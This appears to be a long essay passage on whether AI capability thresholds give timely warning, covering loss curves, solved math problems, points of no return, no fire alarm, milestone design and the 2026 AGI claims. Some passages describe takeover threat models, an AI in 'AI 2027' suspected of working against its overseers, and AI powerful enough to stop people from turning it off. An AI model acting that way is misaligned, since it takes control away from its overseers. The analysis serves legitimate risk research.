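One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI accepts that it had little text to test on. That text came from OpenAI's own code, so the scores may not reflect how well the models predict other writing.

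Even if catching up explains the jump, people outside the company would still see a sudden change. A delayed project can release years of progress in a few months, however gradual the research was.

Loss also didn't reflect most of the progress before 2026. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Models improved greatly in that time through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for good answers, and through learning to reason in writing before answering. Loss doesn't depend on this later stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

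Indexes that combine many benchmarks show nearly the opposite pattern. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that scores for the leading models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar break more than a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same training methods had reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but found none on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

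In 2026 the disagreement went the other way, with a break in OpenAI's loss but none in two of the main indexes. The two kinds of measure put the acceleration in different years, so anyone who had watched only one would have missed something important. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's hypothesis that the 2026 disagreement may arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

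### The wave of solved problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence of a sudden effect. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes a few months in which dozens of open problems were solved, leaving most mathematicians shocked and disoriented. As recently as mid-2025, the news was that AI could match the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Much of the wave of AI results in mathematics came in a single release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. OpenAI counted 63 percent of these as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary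 ChatGPT Pro subscription, so an enormous one-off effort can't explain the results.

A steady rise in ability could still have produced this. Suppose an AI can solve four problems out of 4,000, and its odds of solving each one double every two months. After six months it solves about 32, which specialists might notice. A little over 13 months after the start it solves 372. The odds grew at the same rate throughout, but about 340 of those solutions came after the first six months. The effect is stronger with open problems because mathematicians have already solved the ones they could, so an AI that becomes slightly more capable than they are can start on problems that have accumulated over decades.

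The gaps Ngo describes did not prevent the wave, although people were there to fill them. djbinder notes that humans with heavy AI assistance produced some of the solutions, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof doesn't require a factory or a change in people's habits, and a computer can often check it. Most of the economy isn't like that, so the wave is better evidence of how quickly AI might transform other work with checkable results, such as finding security flaws, than of how quickly it might transform hospitals.

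One recent result is harder to explain as steady growth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well models do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. This matters because written reasoning is one of the few ways to see how an AI reached its answer. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes is ahead of the forecast.

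Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale in OpenAI's chart. The Bay Area comparison assumes that the driver knows what lies ahead. OpenAI knew its models' loss to two decimal places, but nobody could predict from it that a model at 0.76 would start solving famous problems, and nobody can predict from it what a model at 0.69 will do. Pachocki nevertheless wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, which would themselves be thresholds, and not to pass each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models.

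## The objection that thresholds matter only in worlds already lost

Pachocki's limits could help only if companies reached each one while they could still respond. Many people doubt that the usual thresholds for advanced AI meet this condition. They argue that by the time an AI is superintelligent or can survive without people, the events that decide humanity's future will already have happened.

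This objection has at least four versions. Some people think that AI will reach the threshold only after the point of no return. Others think the threshold is irrelevant because weaker AI will already have displaced humanity. Others worry that only a catastrophe will persuade the people who would have to act. The fourth version is about forecasting: nobody can collect on a correct prediction that humans will lose control. An answer to one version may not answer the others.

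### Losing influence before losing control

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts from career planning, where a plan that needs ten years to work is a bad one if AI takes over in eight. It argues for planning around the point of no return instead of the takeover itself, because a takeover may become unavoidable years before it happens. Kokotajlo credits Ord with the same idea. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects are so delayed that it can be too late to prevent the damage long before anyone suffers it.

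Kokotajlo describes three ways in which people could pass this point while they still seemed to be in charge:

- Somebody has built a superhuman AGI and is keeping it confined. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, other groups will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving faster than safety methods, and they make so much money that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition.
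- AI is good at persuasion and little else, but it has made public debate so tribal that no company or government will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI risk have themselves fallen apart as a community.

An AGI threshold would come too late if narrow AI had already captured the economy or public debate. With the confined AGI, the problem is instead that the response takes too long, even though whoever crossed the threshold knows it.

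No capability threshold can mark the point of no return exactly, since the same level of ability can leave more than one outcome open. *AI 2027* has two endings, which split when the people in charge decide what to do about Agent-4, an AI they suspect of working against them. In one ending they declare it innocent, which one forum commenter considers the point of no return, and in the other they rein it in. Agent-4 is equally capable in both endings when they make the decision, so a test of its abilities couldn't have shown which ending would follow.

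### The timing condition

A threshold can prompt useful action only if

date AI reaches the threshold + time to notice + time to respond ≤ point of no return.

Climate scientists make almost the same comparison. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) define urgency in *Climate Tipping Points* as the time it takes to react to an alert (τ) divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome (*T*). If the ratio is above one, they write, "we have lost control". Common Dreams (2019) quotes their estimate that the time left to prevent tipping might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best.

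Lenton and colleagues measure how serious an emergency is by multiplying risk (probability times damage) by urgency (reaction time divided by time left): *E* = *p* × *D* × τ/*T*. This is a sensible way to rank emergencies, but it doesn't show whether an alarm is still useful. If the reaction takes 15 months, *E* is four times as high with five months left as with 20, but there is enough time to react only with 20 months left.

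An invented example shows how the condition works for AI. Suppose it takes three months to establish that an AI has crossed a threshold and another 12 to respond, perhaps by negotiating a halt between governments, for a total of 15 months. Nobody knows when the point of no return will come, but suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it comes six months before the threshold, a 30 percent chance that it comes six months after, and a 30 percent chance that it comes 36 months after. The threshold then helps only in the last case, so it has a 30 percent chance of helping. A precursor threshold that AI reaches 18 months earlier would have a 60 percent chance.

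| Trigger | Months left, early point of no return (40%) | Months left, middle (30%) | Months left, late (30%) | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold itself | −6 | 6 | 36 | 30% |
| Precursor 9 months earlier | 3 | 15 | 45 | 60% |
| Precursor 18 months earlier | 12 | 24 | 54 | 60% |
| Precursor 21 months earlier | 15 | 27 | 57 | 100% |

In this example, a precursor 18 months ahead of the threshold is no better than one nine months ahead, and it would probably cause more false alarms. Responding faster could achieve more than moving the precursor. If governments had drafted their agreement in advance and could respond in nine months instead of 12, the 18-month precursor would help every time. The same threshold can therefore be too late for a government that hasn't prepared and early enough for one that has.

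The example also assumes that AI doesn't affect how long people take to respond. In Kokotajlo's persuasion case it does, because a society that can no longer agree on facts might take years to do what would once have taken months, or might never do it.

### Precursor thresholds

Some people put the point of no return at the automation of AI research. A commenter in a discussion about pausing AI imagined people who were nominally still involved but relied on AIs to explain simplified versions of the new methods. If this view is right, the threshold for automated research and the point of no return are the same event, and a response that starts at the threshold will always come 15 months too late, so only a precursor threshold could help.

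*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), which concerns what AI developers should disclose before releasing a model, calls for tracking "precursory capabilities". These are "but for" skills, simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. The proposal arranges them along a causal path to the dangerous capability, so that a developer can say how many steps remain.

Researchers can find these skills by starting from a threshold that is much too late and reasoning backwards. A safety policy that waited for a self-sufficient AI population would be hopeless. But before AIs could manage without people, they would need robots that could keep a power station running and, before that, robots that could replace a worn part without help. Researchers could see both long before AIs became self-sufficient. This is the best reply to Kokotajlo's argument, because it uses a late threshold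 to identify earlier ones.

This reply is limited because a "but for" skill must come before the dangerous capability, but could do so by a week or by 20 years. A necessary skill can also be a poor warning. An AI would have to read dials to run a power station, but its ability to read them is no sign that AI is about to run one. Skills closer to the dangerous capability cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to respond.

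A skill is also necessary only if nothing else can substitute for it. Someone who reasoned backwards from molecular nanotechnology would watch chemistry laboratories and might miss an AI that gained power through persuasion. It would be safer to work backwards from people's loss of influence along every route to it, including those in which AI isn't very capable.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between one possible precursor, AI that could fill 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is shorter than one year, 50 percent that it is shorter than four, and 75 percent that it is shorter than ten. Interpolating between these figures gives a little over a 25 percent chance that it is shorter than 15 months. If the point of no return came six months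 before the higher threshold, people would need a gap of 21 months, and the chance of a shorter one is about one in three.

So even a precursor like AI that can do most office work could easily come too late. It could also come far too early. Alexander gives a one-in-four chance that the gap lasts more than ten years, and it's hard to imagine governments keeping up an emergency halt for that long.

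The price of false alarms depends on what the response costs. Let *C* be the cost of responding once and *B* the value of the harm that a timely response would prevent. In the worked example, responding at the threshold is worth 0.3*B* − *C* on average. If the 18-month precursor prompts *n* responses for every real danger, it is worth 0.6*B* − *nC*. The precursor is better when

*n* < 1 + 0.3*B*/*C*.

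If the harm is ten times the cost of responding, *n* must be below four, which allows fewer than three false alarms for each real one. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, *B* would be so large that almost any number of false alarms would seem worth it. The formula leaves out how false alarms affect the people who have to respond. If those people came to ignore half of all later warnings, the precursor would help only 30 percent of the time, no better than the threshold itself.

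### Whether the point of no return is a date

In a discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one commenter agreed that people have to prevent an event before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because it depends on what means of prevention people have. The commenter gave the example of catching a falling ball in a net. If the net can hold the ball at speeds up to 20 metres per second, the last moment to catch it is about two seconds after its release. If the net can hold it at twice that speed, the last moment is at about four seconds. It would make no sense to work out the last moment and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

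Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with some influence to lose. The commenter still objected that real influence is too complicated to run out at an identifiable moment. The commenter said people lost some when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on making AI safe, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that the definition concerns the influence people have now, however much they have already lost, and that the point of no return comes when they lose most of what remains.

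The commenter is right that there may be no single date, and the original post had allowed for a gradual loss over several years. But late thresholds are still a problem if the loss is gradual. Suppose people's influence over AI halves every year. If they need 15 months to act after AI crosses a threshold, they will act with 42 percent of the influence they had at the crossing. If a precursor warns them 18 months earlier, they can act three months before the crossing, with 119 percent of that influence. In this version, unlike in the table, every extra month of warning helps.

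rosehadshar (2023), in *What’s going on with ‘crunch time’?*, offers a more realistic picture. She imagines all the decisions that will affect how transformative AI turns out. They differ in importance and in how easily a given person can influence them, and they may be spread out or bunched together in a short period. They could also end suddenly because a takeover has happened. A threshold would be well placed if it came just before a bunch of important decisions, even if many others had already gone by.

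Acting as early as possible isn't always best, either. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post observed that people can steer less with each year that passes, but also understand better where they are steering. Someone trying to make AI safe in 1960 would have had far more time than researchers do now, but almost no idea what to work on.

Gabriel Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. At the soft point, people no longer want to turn them off, because AI has become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or even their romantic relationships. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and to be about as hard to reverse. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so losing it isn't permanent. Alfour replied that it would be permanent if AI had captured so much of society that no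 independent will to govern was left.

Another reader mentioned a small sign of the soft point. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. This is weak evidence, since companies often bring back popular products and OpenAI could still have refused. If Alfour is right, capability tests are even less able to locate the point of no return, because they measure what an AI can do and the soft point depends on what people want.

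Kokotajlo's argument therefore applies to any threshold used as an alarm without checking how much time it leaves to act. It is strongest against superintelligence and self-sufficiency, and much weaker against thresholds chosen for their lead time.

### Displacement by weaker AI

In a forum argument about nanotechnology, one commenter tried to estimate what a superintelligence could invent with almost no experiments. The commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists thinking for a billion years with perfect memories, and gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of success. An opponent gave them no chance, comparing the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. But the first commenter had already said that the answer wasn't very important, because "humanity will already be obsoleted by weaker AIs" before such a superintelligence exists.

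This differs from Kokotajlo's argument, in which a threshold may describe the danger correctly but be reached too late. Here the ability that defines the threshold does not affect what happens to humanity.

The strength of this objection depends on the time between the weaker AI and the stronger one. Another forum commenter considered a gap of 20 years. People would then have 20 years of experience with dangerous AI before the overwhelming kind arrived, and what they did in that time would shape the outcome, so planning for the later threshold now would have little point. If the gap were only a year or so, most of the preparation for the later threshold would have to happen before AI reached the earlier one.

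Alexander's estimates are a reason to take the later threshold seriously. In most of the futures he considers likely, AI surpasses the top human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Weaker AI can't have displaced people from jobs it hasn't reached. It might still have displaced them where it matters most, such as in AI companies or armies, but that is a narrower claim than saying humanity will be obsolete.

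People could also be obsolete as workers without losing control, just as a business owner can know less about the business than the staff do and still be in charge. If the weaker AIs still did what people told them to, people would still decide whether to build a stronger one, and its abilities would matter a great deal.

Optimists start from the same premise. One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that by the time AI could build advanced nanotechnology, earlier waves of technology would have transformed the world, including its defences. Another expected that safe superintelligences would already be building it by then, so a dangerous newcomer could not compete with them in the long run. In both futures, AI reaches a very high threshold and humanity hasn't lost. An emergency halt would then be a mistake, but governments might still want to know that AI had crossed the threshold, because other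 countries could now build previously impossible weapons.

The argument about weaker AI is therefore a good reason to set a lower threshold, at the level of whichever AI would do the displacing. It isn't a reason to abandon thresholds, because anyone who believes it has to say how capable the weaker AI must be.

A threshold can also be useful without serving as a warning. By debating self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee traced much of their disagreement to robot production and unwritten knowledge. They would have learned this even if humanity were certain to lose control long before AI became self-sufficient.

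### No fire alarm

Even if AI crosses a threshold early enough for people to act, the threshold doesn't help if nobody responds. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people shouldn't count on a response, because there is no fire alarm for AGI.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time.

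The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. When the alarm rings, everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks AI will produce plenty of warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned that AI had improved, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than many had supposed.

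Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to do much better. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly answered, one of them naming a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

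Yudkowsky also looked at what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or meet an AI that seemed intelligent in ways they couldn't explain. The first would leave almost no time, and he thought the second would never happen, since companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still hard.

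A reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty alone can explain some of this. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last. That forecast is sound, and studying earlier rolls wouldn't improve it. Warning is possible if the process has stages. Suppose the person must instead succeed twice, with a one-in-ten chance on each roll. The expected wait is again 20 rolls at the start, but it drops to ten after the first success. Precursor thresholds can improve forecasts only if the path to dangerous AI has stages like this.

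Yudkowsky's prediction that people would go on disagreeing has held up well. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and in late summer 2026 OpenAI's executives still disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI.

The claim that nobody acts without an alarm is less certain. One reader had privately listed a computer victory at Go among the things to expect before the end, and became much more worried when it happened. A commenter on the EA Forum noted that the British government's AI Safety Institute set out to develop tests for deceptive AI before there was evidence of any AI pretending to share its makers' goals. Both the reader and the institute had decided in advance what to watch for.

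A similar answer emerged in a forum thread on milestones in AI safety. The original poster asked which technical advances, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is trying to deceive people, should change plans for governing AI. Someone replied with Yudkowsky's essay and added that nothing short of a catastrophe would convince government planners. The original poster answered that the milestones were for people who already took the risk seriously and didn't need to wait for the rest of the world. The poster also wanted to make tests of AI models part of safety standards, so that results would have consequences agreed on in advance.

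A threshold used in this way doesn't have to persuade anyone when AI crosses it. Fire alarms also depend on preparation, such as the drills that teach schoolchildren to leave when the bell rings. Another reader of the essay suggested that even a fairly arbitrary advance in AI could serve as an alarm if people had practised responding to it.

But somebody still has to persuade companies and governments to make the commitment. Yudkowsky would doubt that they can be relied on, because he thinks institutions that have ignored a large danger for years rarely become competent after one more warning. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords. He wouldn't expect it to fix its security after a hundred million of them leaked. There is some hope, because a promise about a distant event demands little at first, so people may agree to it before they are ready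 to act. That also makes the promise easier to break once keeping it becomes hard.

Yudkowsky asks people who want more evidence before acting to imagine that everyone agreed on the odds of AGI arriving within some number of years and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, a lack of evidence about AI was never what stopped them. His argument holds for people in that position, because crossing another threshold will change little. It has much less force against a threshold that triggers a step people have already agreed to take.

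### Bets that nobody can collect

Someone who correctly bets that AI will take over by 2035 can't expect to enjoy the winnings or gain a better reputation. Scores for such forecasts will also be biased. Suppose the true chance of a takeover within ten years is 20 percent, and that nobody would score forecasts after a takeover. A forecaster who said zero would have a perfect record whenever forecasts were scored, so they would always look better than one who said 20 percent.

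Paying in advance solves part of this problem. Suppose a sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if humans are still in charge. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of a takeover at 40 percent would accept any repayment below about $167 (100/0.6), and a sceptic who puts it at 2 percent would accept any above about $102. They can agree on a sum in between, and the pessimist can use the money before any takeover. The sceptic still has to trust the pessimist to save enough to repay the loan, despite the pessimist's doubts that it will ever come due.

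The point of no return makes even this arrangement unfair to the pessimist. If it passes in 2029, the loan falls due in 2036 and the takeover comes in 2040, the pessimist was right but still has to repay the loan. Betting on the point of no return wouldn't help, because nobody can observe it. One forecaster on the EA Forum gave it a 20 percent chance of passing within five years, and accepted that the forecast should be marked down in the usual way if it didn't. But after five years, people could still be alive and apparently in charge whether or not it had passed.

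The complaint about bets is therefore correct for any threshold that AI could cross only by ending human control. It doesn't apply to a high threshold that safe AI might also reach, because the winners could still collect if safe AI reached it. It also doesn't apply to precursor thresholds, which AI should reach while people still have a use for the money. The bettors would only have to agree on how to tell that AI had reached one.

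## Whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed

It can be hard to agree on how to tell when a threshold has been crossed. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, about 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman gave four conditions for a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, and it should indicate real effects on the economy and society. It should also test the ability people care about rather than an easier substitute, and leave no room for solutions that satisfy the wording but miss the point.

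Many past milestones failed one of the last two conditions. Once computers mastered chess, people learned that it was a poor substitute for reasoning, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Newman's example of a trick solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book written by a simple program called Racter. It met the milestone of an AI writing a published book, but it interested people only because a computer had written it.

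### Work that disappears once AI can do it

Newman therefore looked for milestones in real work, such as the share of open requests for improvements to public software projects that an AI could handle, the share of jobs on freelance websites that it could do, and whether it had displaced workers in a given occupation. But he found these milestones "self-polluting", because work that AI can do soon disappears from the pool.

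Suppose a software project has 1,000 open requests and an AI can handle the easiest 600. It scores 60 percent on the day of its release. After people use it to clear those 600 requests, it scores zero on the remaining 400. A better AI that could have handled the easiest 800 of the original requests would then score 50 percent, because it can handle 200 of the 400 that are left. That is lower than the weaker AI's first score.

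David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested counting the share of completed requests that AI handled without human help. This measure would show the combined effect of all the AI in use, but only after a delay, and it couldn't test a new model. The share might also rise just because people filed more easy requests once handling them cost almost nothing.

Freezing the list of requests would stop the pollution, but Newman considered this impractical. The project's maintainers, who judge whether a change is good enough, can't be frozen along with it, and the solutions might end up in the data developers use to train later models, which would make the list easier over time. A list that keeps taking new requests, by contrast, gets harder as AI improves.

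Newman thought only two of his milestones met all four conditions. One was acing the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. The other was doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

The Putnam mathematics competition is no longer a useful marker. Manheim reports in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that language models are getting perfect scores on the hardest contest mathematics that people attempt. Newman considered the Putnam slightly easier than making new discoveries, and AI has since made many. Luck can't explain the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026, though Newman warned that it might explain an AI's first few discoveries.

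The laundry milestone is as clear as the Putnam one, but somebody has to arrange the test. The robot must succeed consistently in several real homes that neither it nor its makers have seen before. It may ask the owner where things are, as a house-sitter would. A company's film of a robot folding shirts wouldn't be enough. The evidence in the biggest argument so far about whether AI has crossed a threshold wouldn't be enough either, because that argument was about software.

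### The AGI claims of September 2026

The argument began on 3 September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He said people might later date AGI's arrival to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

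Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to sell it many more chips. Earlier that day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

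Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but he gave no definition that anyone could use to check it. In March, he had described AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that his September post didn't mention that test. Nobody had seen Astra build such a company.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had listed ten varied tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research consultancy Forrester, objects that several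 of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair at least for the screenplay, which very few people could write.

Other people think AGI arrived years earlier or hasn't arrived yet. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term became popular, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Most of these disagreements were about what counts as general intelligence, so better measurements of Astra wouldn't have resolved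 them.

The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, tried to check the claims against tests researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers proposals from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to DeepMind's Levels of AGI, and concludes that no test is generally accepted. Astra's benchmark results ranged from 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, and nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other proposed tests. The comparison for the imitation game had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

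AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Huang's claim was about Astra, but the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together.

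Financial markets didn't settle the matter either. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent, while those of some companies closely tied to OpenAI rose. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal because AGI could raise interest rates and so reduce the present value of future profits. He would watch real interest rates, or rates after inflation, which he expects to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Those rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra had added little. Real interest rates are a reasonable guide to the growth investors expect, but they wouldn't reflect an AI whose abilities investors had misunderstood, or one that became dangerous before it affected growth.

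### The model or the system around it

The result that attracted the most attention was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people, so an AI can't do well by trying every possible move. Before launching the test, its makers tried the games on about 500 members of the public.

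ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores, because the test's makers ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long.

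| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9 percent also cost less than the one that scored 62.7 percent, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

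OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

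OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its complaint is reasonable, since human players didn't forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize replies that a common harness allows fair comparisons between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The two harnesses soon led to a misleading comparison. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

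A human-level score is also easy to overestimate. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games, although ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games. Even Astra's 62.7 percent may be better than an average person would do, but the comparison is rough because Astra played a different set. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried.

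Whether a threshold should apply to the model or the whole system depends on the threshold's purpose. Choosing between two models requires testing them with the same harness, but assessing danger requires knowing what a model can do with the best harness anyone could build, because a person who wanted to misuse it wouldn't stick to the standard one.

It is hard to date when a model crosses a threshold, because its score can depend on the software around it. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built later. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its release because another company has written better software for it. A developer that tests its models only before release would miss such a crossing.

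Neither of Astra's scores shows that it is AGI, and ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Other tests showed less progress. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, the same as the model it replaced. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publication, although some changes favoured its rivals. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the AI data company Snorkel AI, told the magazine that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what they changed.

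### When a test runs out

Within months, ARC-AGI-3 was nearly useless for comparing the best models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 later scored 30.2 percent, beating the previous record by more than 22 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, a version of Google's Gemini 4 at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. Scores this high can't show whether any of these models is far more capable than the test requires.

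The third ARC-AGI test, which consists of games, still separates weaker models. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the first test and 81.7 percent on the second, but only 2.6 percent on the third. Someone who had used the first test as the threshold for general reasoning would have concluded that the model had crossed it, even though it could barely play the games in the third.

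Saturation, when models score close to the maximum on a test, is a particular problem for safety. If an AI fails an easy hacking test, its developer has some evidence that it can't carry out a much harder attack. But a perfect score doesn't show the limit of what an AI can do, since an AI that just manages every task gets the same result as one that could do tasks a hundred times harder. Testers can therefore rule out that an AI has crossed a threshold only while there are tests it fails.

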